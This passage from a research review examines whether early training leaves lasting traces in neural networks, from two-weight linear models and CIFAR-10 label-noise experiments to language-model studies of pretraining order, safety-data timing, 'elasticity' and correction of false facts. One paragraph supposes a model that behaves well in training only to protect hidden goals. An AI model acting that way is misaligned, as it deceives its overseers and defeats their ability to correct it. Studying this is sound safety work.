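The two-weight linear network, which multiplies its input by *ab*, also shows how a perfect fit can preserve the starting point. Let *g* be the slope of the loss with respect to *ab*. In continuous-time gradient descent, *a* changes at a rate of −*gb* and *b* at a rate of −*ga*. Both *a*² and *b*² therefore change at a rate of −2*gab*, and the difference

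$$D=a^2-b^2$$

never changes. Many pairs of weights fit the data equally well, and *D* determines which of them training reaches. If the network ends with *ab* = *p*, then

$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{D^2+4p^2}$$

For example, if training starts from *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, *D* is −35. If the correct product is 1, training ends near *a* = 0.17 and *b* = 5.92, where the loss is zero and *D* is still −35. The weights *a* = *b* = 1 would fit just as well.

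### Three clocks of forgetting

Real training can erase *D* because it departs from this ideal, and Das and colleagues propose a separate clock for each kind of departure. A clock adds up the strength of one effect over all *K* training steps, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step *k*, *b* now stands for the batch size and λ is the strength of weight decay:

$$C_{\text{SGD}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\eta_k^2}{b},\qquad C_{\text{decay}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda\,\eta_k,\qquad C_{\text{Adam}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k$$

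The SGD clock comes from taking steps of finite size. In the two-weight network, one step multiplies *D* by 1 − η²*g*². With a learning rate η of 0.001, η² is a millionth, so each step changes *D* very little. Once the average gradient has fallen to zero, *g* is nonzero only because of random variation between batches. The average square of that variation is proportional to 1/*b*, so small batches speed up this clock.

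Weight decay shrinks *a* and *b* at the same relative rate, so *D* decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$ regardless of the gradient. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so the changes in *a*² and *b*² no longer cancel, and *D* can change in proportion to η instead of η². Das and colleagues proved these statements for linear networks. They proved that Adam can change *D* much faster, but not that it always shrinks *D*.

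The ResNet results fit the SGD clock well. The table gives its approximate value for runs without weight decay, ignoring the gradual lowering of the learning rate in the 300-epoch runs:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
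| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

Although the runs lasted 5,000 epochs, they were short by this measure of training time. Raising the learning rate tenfold increases it as much as training for a hundred times as many epochs.

The weight-decay clock passes a similar check. At a batch size of 128, two settings give the same clock value of 0.94. The spread was 18.5 points with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, and 17.4 points with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.001. Raising λ to 0.005 at the higher learning rate increased the clock value to 4.7 and cut the spread to 0.9 points. Most of these runs used a single seed.

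The clocks are still only a rough guide. The SGD clock assumes that no single setting of the weights fits every batch. Das and colleagues' two-weight simulation of SGD guaranteed this by cycling through targets of 0, 1 and 2, which the product of the two weights cannot match all at once. A network that fits every training image has small gradients on every batch, so it forgets less per step than the clock indicates. The three clocks also measure different effects, so a value of 5 on one is not equivalent to 5 on another.

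### From starting weights to wrong labels

The second stage of training acts on the weights it receives, however they arose, so any large or unbalanced weights left by wrong labels should fade through the same processes that reduce the influence of random starting weights. Training on random labels does tend to enlarge the weights, and the remedies that worked for Liu and colleagues all either speed up at least one of these processes or keep the gradients from vanishing.

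Two earlier studies used the same weight decay but reached very different values on the weight-decay clock. With momentum counted as a tenfold increase in the learning rate, the clock reaches about 29 in the first 150 epochs of Liu and colleagues' second stage, but only about 0.5 in all 800 epochs of Igl and colleagues'. In the ResNet-9 experiments, most of the spread remained when the clock was below 1, and most of it was gone when the clock was near 5.

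The effect of momentum also depends on the other training settings. Momentum nearly closed the gap for Liu and colleagues, who started with a learning rate of 0.1, but it barely reduced the effect of scale for Das and colleagues, who used a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128.

However, a network that has memorised wrong labels differs from a fresh one not only in scale but also in having learned features and making confident wrong predictions. Das and colleagues did not test the effect of either difference, and some evidence suggests that the analogy fails here. Adam nearly erased the starting scale, yet Ash and Adams found that networks trained with Adam still lost accuracy after a first stage on half the data, and Lee and colleagues found lasting harm from noisy labels with a version of Adam. An optimiser can apparently remove the effect of large weights without removing poor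 features. Repeating the scale experiment with networks that have memorised random labels, with and without rescaling their weights to the original size, would separate the effect of large weights from that of poor features.

Das and colleagues also worked only with residual networks on CIFAR-10.

### When a tiny change diverts training

Other experiments change the starting weights very slightly and compare the results, to test whether training depends on the weights' exact values as well as their overall scale.

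To compare two trained networks, researchers often average their weights in different proportions and measure the loss along the way. If the networks have weights θ and θ′ and the training loss is ℓ, the loss barrier between them is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\bigr)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Bigr]$$

When the barrier is near zero, loss stays low along the straight line between the two solutions. Researchers call such networks linearly connected and usually describe them as lying in the same basin. Networks separated by a high barrier lie in different basins.

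An early version of this experiment, *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), copied a network at different points in training and continued training the copies on differently ordered batches. Copies made at the start ended in different basins, while those made after two or three epochs ended in the same one but still disagreed on some test images. The later the split, the less they disagreed. The researchers called these first epochs chaotic. The table *K* of similarities between training examples, which governs how correcting one prediction changes the others, also changed fastest during this period.

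Different batch orders disturb a network at every step, so this experiment can't show how small a disturbance is enough. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one of them once, and then trained both on the same batches with the same random image alterations. Without the change, the copies would have stayed identical.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send copies of a small residual network into different basins on CIFAR-10. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training produced a much lower barrier between the copies. By halfway, only a very large change, a tenth the size of the starting weights, still produced any barrier. Early in training, the direction of the change hardly mattered, which suggests that the instability comes from the state of the network rather than an unlucky choice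 of weight.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a disturbance of size 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16, disturbances before about step 2,500 led to a high barrier and different answers on test images, while later ones had little effect. In the smaller ResNet-20, this change came between about steps 100 and 500.

The early steps largely settle which basin a network ends in, but later training still affects what it learns there. In this later phase, the similarities between examples kept changing within a narrow range. When Zhou and colleagues froze them by switching to a linear approximation of the network, test accuracy was generally lower the earlier they switched.

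Training can be sensitive to the starting weights without the final network retaining a memory of them. In the scale experiments, larger starting weights predictably led to lower accuracy. Changing a single starting weight leads to a different solution, but the changed and unchanged copies of the network reach similar accuracy, and nothing suggests that one could tell from the final network which weight had changed. The same training methods can even reduce memory while increasing sensitivity. Das and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay erased the effect of scale, but Kwok and colleagues found that both made training more sensitive to small disturbances.

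A retrained network can end in a different basin from an ordinary one without having kept anything from the wrong labels, because two ordinary runs that differ in one starting weight also end in different basins. A consistently higher test error, such as Mao and colleagues found, is better evidence that the wrong labels had a lasting effect.

It is less clear how sensitive a network is when it has just memorised random labels, which Kwok and colleagues did not test. They found that networks given ordinary pre-training on one image collection were much more stable when they trained on another. Longer pre-training generally helped, but in some language models the most heavily pre-trained version was the least stable.

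### Different weights, similar predictions

These results need not conflict with those of Mao and colleagues, who found that networks with different starting weights followed almost the same path through prediction space, because networks with different weights can make the same predictions. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the weights are 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of its input, and swapping the units gives the same function. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes both weights zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. The barrier between the two networks is therefore high, even though their predictions are identical.

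Kwok and colleagues tested whether their barriers arose only because the two copies had their units in a different order. They reordered one copy's units to match the other's as closely as they could, but the barriers did not fall. A better matching method might lower them, but the copies' last hidden layers also responded differently to the same images, and the differences were larger where the barriers were higher. The diverted networks therefore seem to differ in what they compute, not just in the order of their units.

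Networks that start from different random weights can remain different after training and still agree on the training images, because the loss pulls them all towards the same answers there. The difference is easier to see on test images, as shown by the disagreement that Zhou and colleagues measured.

The distance between two sets of weights does not reliably indicate how much the networks differ. Larger distances went with higher barriers in Kwok and colleagues' small image networks, but the two had little or no relation in fine-tuned language models.

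### Wrong labels in a short first phase

If the first few hundred steps matter so much, wrong labels in those steps might do lasting harm even if the network has no time to memorise them. The closest test comes from research on sparse networks, which are networks with most of their weights removed.

The usual procedure trains a full network briefly, saves its weights, and then finishes training it. It removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their saved values and retrains, repeating this until few weights remain. The final sparse network can match the full network's accuracy if the weights were saved a few hundred steps into training, but it is much less accurate if they were saved at the random start. The sparse network's accuracy therefore measures whether the short first phase left something useful in the weights.

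In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) used entirely random labels in the first phase. Up to 10 epochs of this gave no improvement over random starting weights, and longer training lowered accuracy. Training the network to recognise how far each picture had been rotated, which doesn't require the true labels, gave a similar benefit to training on the true labels but took about 32 times as long.

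*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) used a milder version. It randomised 10% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels during a first phase of 200 or 400 steps and used the correct labels afterwards. About a tenth of the random labels were right by chance, so 9% or 45% of all labels were wrong. The more labels were randomised, the less accurate the sparse networks became. With 50% randomised, the first phase left the network no better off than its random starting weights, whether it used all the images or a random subset.

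The benefit survived when the first phase used only the easiest images. Paul and colleagues scored each image by the average size of the error

$$\lVert p(x)-y\rVert$$

where *p*(*x*) is the list of predicted probabilities and *y* the assigned label, written as a 1 for that class and 0 for the others. They averaged over ten networks trained on the same partly randomised labels. Mislabelled images had large errors, so choosing the lowest scores removed most of them. With either level of randomisation, 200 steps on the easiest images gave better sparse networks than 400 steps on all of them. This is not a cheap remedy, because scoring the images took 7,800 steps for each of the ten networks.

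Easy images also made training more stable. On two other image collections with correct labels, Paul and colleagues copied the network at the end of the first phase and trained the copies on differently ordered batches. When the first phase used easy images, the loss barriers between the copies were about as low as when it used all the images for twice as many steps. Low barriers were a better predictor of the final sparse network's accuracy than the full network's accuracy at the end of the first phase.

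In this experiment, a first phase with half-random labels did not help the network, but left it no worse than an untrained one. Liu and colleagues found much greater harm, a 29-point loss, after a long first stage with plain SGD. The two experiments' training settings differed in several ways, including momentum and weight decay, but the few hundred steps used here are also far too few to memorise tens of thousands of random labels. Consistent with this, Frankle and colleagues found that random labels began to do harm only when the first phase lasted longer than 10 epochs.

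## Early training data in language models

Developers usually train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do a particular job.

Language model training differs from the experiment with relabelled photographs. A language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. Fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining and uses different text instead of relabelling the same examples. If the model keeps some early behaviour, this may be because it saw more data for that behaviour, not because the data came first.

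In a true two-stage reversal, researchers would train a language model on wrong answers, retrain it on correct answers to the same questions, and compare it with a model that never learned the wrong answers. Few language-model studies do this, and the rest are only analogous to the CIFAR-10 experiment.

### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. When path dependence is high, the circuits a network learns early (the parts that carry out particular computations) largely determine the final model. These circuits vary from run to run and last through training, so predicting the outcome requires following the order in which the network learns things. When path dependence is low, different runs produce similar models. Late training often replaces early circuits with better ones, and a fixed rule, such as a preference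 for circuits with fewer connections, might predict the result.

Their diagrams show how these cases could arise. In one, a network can learn features A and B in either order and reach the same final model. In another, A leads to C and B leads to D. C and D exclude each other, so the early features decide the outcome. There may be a route from one outcome to the other, but training stops before the network takes it. A third diagram starts in the same way, but a later component, E, destroys both C and D. Anyone who inspected the network before E appeared would wrongly think its outcome was settled. The retrained CIFAR-10 networks resembled the first diagram on the training images and the second on the test images.

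Hebbar and Hubinger care about path dependence because it affects whether developers can predict a model's goals. Suppose C makes a model accept human correction, and D makes it behave well in training only to protect other goals. If path dependence is high, developers could check for C halfway through training, when the model is still simple enough to understand, and expect it to last. They could also intervene early to favour C. This would matter for a system that learns to run a factory and later becomes able to build weapons, because nobody can safely test everything it might then do.

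High path dependence also has disadvantages. Laboratories might have to copy each other's training procedures very closely to train models with the same goals, and they would find it harder to design training that reliably favours one kind of solution. Low path dependence would make results more consistent between laboratories, but a good property could vanish late in training.

Hebbar and Hubinger suggested reasons why path dependence might be high or low, without taking a side. Early features might increase it by removing the gradients that would build later ones, which would block them from forming. Sudden late changes of the kind seen in grokking might reduce it by wiping out early circuits. They proposed measuring how well a half-trained model predicts the final one, and how well a separate run with slightly different settings predicts it. They left open whether a high score on one measure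 tends to go with a low score on the other.

### What readers replied

Much of the evidence came from readers' comments. One pointed out that induction heads, small circuits that continue repeated patterns, form at about the same point in training across many model sizes and designs, which suggests low path dependence. Another cited research on "ossification", in which pretraining makes a model harder to adapt, as evidence for high path dependence. A third argued that path dependence probably varies between training methods, so developers should treat it as something they can choose. In that case, Hubinger and Hebbar's question about whether path dependence is high or low would have no single answer.

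One reader was willing to bet that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, since researchers can generally replicate results. Another offered to bet against this, citing a small network trained on toy data. With an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, the network learned a different boundary between the classes than it did without one. When the penalty was applied for only the first 100 steps or so, it still affected the boundary at least 5,000 steps later.

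The data and labels stayed the same throughout, so this is not a label reversal, but it resembles the image experiments with plain SGD. Another comment noted that large systems use AdamW, which includes weight decay, so results for plain SGD may not apply to them.

The two sides of the bet partly disagreed about what counts as path dependence. An outcome might occur in only one of 10¹⁵ random starts and still be easy to produce deliberately, for example with 100 penalised training steps. The sceptic accepted this but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference in ordinary runs. Comparing random seeds therefore cannot show whether early interventions last.

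Another reader expected the path dependence that matters most for safety to come from models that influence their own training data, as in reinforcement learning. A model that avoids an action early on may never collect the experience that would teach it otherwise. Ordinary pretraining lacks this feedback because the collection of text is fixed.

### How much pretraining runs differ

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and used about 300 billion tokens. The random seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches, so the runs do not separate their effects.

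Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, which had sudden jumps in loss. The models were less consistent in their individual answers. On science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, two models answering a question with four equally popular options would choose the same one about 63% of the time.

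After about 10,000 steps, or 7% of training, a model's agreement with its own final answers was about 0.5, roughly the same as the agreement between two finished runs with different seeds. Agreement with the final answers then rose for the rest of training.

The weight statistics of the two failed runs diverged from those of the other runs long before the failed runs lost accuracy. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably from such statistics.

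Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of models trained from five seeds at each of these sizes. The models started with nearly uniform predictions. Between about steps 16 and 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, though every model kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ones did not.

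For rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they had started. Average loss can therefore hide differences in what models learn, as similar test accuracy did for image networks. However, these differences arose between ordinary runs, so they are not traces of early data that later data contradicted.

### Separating order from amount

Reordering the same pretraining data is a more direct test. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic measures of difficulty. The models went through the same sequence of training phases under all four orders, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. Order affected training stability mainly in the smaller models.

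*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) controls for the choice of data when testing the effect of its order. The researchers took models that had trained on text in order of difficulty, found the point at which each performed best, and retrained on the text seen up to that point in random order. The shuffled text gave better results than a random sample of the full collection but worse results than the ordered text, so both selection and order seemed to help. The comparison favours the ordered runs, though, because the researchers stopped at those runs' best point. It also doesn't show whether the advantage would last with further training.

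Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, linked language models more directly to experiments with random labels. They trained small fully connected networks on images with random labels for 30,000 steps, then mainly on true labels for another 120,000. Narrow networks ended with much higher error than networks trained on true labels from the start, but the gap nearly disappeared in wide networks. Accuracy on the original random labels had fallen sharply, so the early training could do lasting harm even when networks no longer gave the old answers.

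The wide networks also reused fewer of the units that had been most active during the first stage. This suggests that they had enough spare units to learn the new task with those instead, although the overlap alone doesn't prove it. The greater reuse in narrow networks may also be related to the legacy-feature problem. The experiment did not simply switch from random labels to true ones, because the two kinds of labels used separate output layers and every fourth step of the second stage used new random labels.

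Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, they used English for some models and other data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the rest. The second half was the same for both groups, with 75% English and 25% other data. Models that started with other data ended with higher loss on English at every size.

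This difference could come from the amount of English as well as the order of training. The English-first models spent 87.5% of their steps on English, and the others 37.5%. The researchers judged each half long enough for the models to converge, but the largest model saw only about 1.4 bytes of text per weight over the whole run, so extra English could well have helped it. Training an English-first and an English-last model on equal amounts of English would separate the two effects.

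Their proposed remedy has the same problem. It replaces 30% of updates throughout training with updates on a sample of English from the later stage. This lowered the English loss of models that started with other data, but it also raised the share of their training steps that used English from 37.5% to about 56%.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question about the timing of safety data. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, introducing rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, the models saw only text judged safe.

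Immediately after pretraining, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the least likely to complete harmful requests under ordinary sampling. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. With a search method that avoids text the model flags as harmful, starting at 0% was best. The best starting point depended on both later training and how text was generated from the model.

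A later start also means less safety data. Starting at the beginning did not give the best result in every comparison, so a rule that more safety data is always better cannot explain the results. A moderate amount might still work better than a large one, whatever its timing. Testing the same amount of safety data at different times would help separate the effects of amount and timing. Repeated pretraining runs would also help, because the reported variation comes only from sampling the models' answers.

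### Whether fine-tuned models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and test two parts of it.

To test resistance to fine-tuning, researchers saved three versions of a model during one pass through a fine-tuning dataset. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models with 7 to 13 billion weights and three datasets. For one 7-billion-weight model, the loss was 0.159 in this direction and 0.202 in the other, but some other gaps were tiny.

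Ji and colleagues conclude that training a model back toward an earlier version is easier than training it forward to a later one. But the two directions used different answers, so the loss going back could be lower partly because the earlier versions' answers are easier for any model to predict.

In the other test, which is closer to a reversal, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, such as positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more desirable examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster in the second stage and ended up lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and in versions of a model pretrained for longer, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

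The last stage trained the models directly on undesirable behaviour, so a decline alone does not show that pretraining caused them to revert. A faster decline might come from the models' confidence, because confidently wrong predictions produce large gradients. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that examples with large gradients are the most likely to trigger reversion. Confidence less easily explains why models with more training on desirable behaviour ended up worse.

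The explanation that Ji and colleagues propose concerns the amount of data. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since better predictions allow shorter codes. If a model has compressed a large dataset $D_1$ and a small one $D_2$, adding a little new data changes its fit to each roughly according to

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1\sim|D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where |*D*| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in fit. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data would change about 10,000 times as much.

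The derivation treats the model as compressing all the data jointly, so the theory would make the same prediction if the small dataset had come first. Even if the theory is right, it explains why a large first stage outweighs a small second one, but not why early data would have a special influence. Ji and colleagues also assumed a particular distribution for the data and did not test elasticity throughout pretraining.

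### Whether activations record training order

The clearest evidence that models retain a trace of the order of their training data comes from an experiment with stages of equal size. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on six sets of facts about famous people, one after another. They replaced the names with made-up ones so that the model could not rely on pretraining. Each set covered different people but used the same kinds of question, and the model trained on each for five epochs.

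They then averaged the model's internal activations for the people in each set. Along one direction, the six averages followed the order in which the model had trained on the sets. A linear probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probe had not seen. When they mixed all six sets from the start, probes did no better than chance, so differences between the sets cannot explain the result.

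The trace mostly reflected how recently the model had seen each set. Retraining on an old set moved it to the recent end of the line, and training on one set for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it in that direction. After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent does little to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task. They also trained without weight decay, which might have helped erase it.

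After a little extra fine-tuning, a model could report with about 80% accuracy which of two stages had introduced a person. This shows that the model can use the information, but not that it normally does so. The trace of individual questions was much weaker than that of people, and mixed training removed it completely. None of the facts contradicted each other, so the experiment tested whether the model retained information about the order of training, not what happens when later training contradicts earlier training.

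### Correcting false statements

In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model still assigned some facts a higher probability than it had before learning them, even after it could no longer answer questions about them. Retention depended mainly on how the later facts were presented. The model answered 8–9% of questions about the original fact when the later ones were repeated statements, but 44–48% when they were varied examples. The later facts did not contradict the first, so this experiment too is only analogous to relabelling.

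In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on false capitals for 11 countries, then on the correct ones. Control models were trained on the correct capitals in both stages. After 2,048 correction steps, the models first trained on false capitals ranked the correct capital higher in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons.

The researchers also tested whether the models could use the facts in a game that never appeared in training. The game has eight city cards, one of which shows the capital of a given country. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. After correction, the misinformed models' answers led to the right card in 10.8% of games, compared with 88.4% for the controls and the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

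The false capitals had mostly disappeared, since the game picked them on only 25 of 825 boards. The models had instead become bad at the yes-or-no questions. They answered only 39.1% correctly even when the true and false capitals were in the same group and believing the false one would not change the answer. The controls answered 86.1% correctly. Before correction, the misinformed models had scored 81–94% in the game, so the harm appeared during the second stage.

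As on CIFAR-10, models with different training histories gave the same correct answers to the questions they had trained on but differed on a new test. Checking only for the wrong answers would have missed this lasting difference, because it was not a stored copy of those answers.

The result comes from three runs of one model, which had already learned many of the true capitals in pretraining. The model was therefore trained on true statements, then false ones, then true ones again, unlike a network that starts with random labels. In similar tests with other models and facts, some controls also became bad at the game, so Tian and Rizoiu could not attribute the harm to the false statements.

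The damage was also less consistent when the first stage mixed false statements with true ones. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons and scored 82.7% in the game, and their early training helped in some runs and hurt in others. They still preferred the truth less strongly than the controls did. When told to use the false capital, they chose it on 125 of 165 boards, and the controls chose it on 72.

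Further training alone also did not remove the false statements. When the second stage left out the affected countries, the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In the image experiments, correctly labelled dogs helped a network correct its errors on other dogs, but a network that learns one country's capital learns little about another's. Some effects of deliberately corrupted pretraining data can also survive later fine-tuning.
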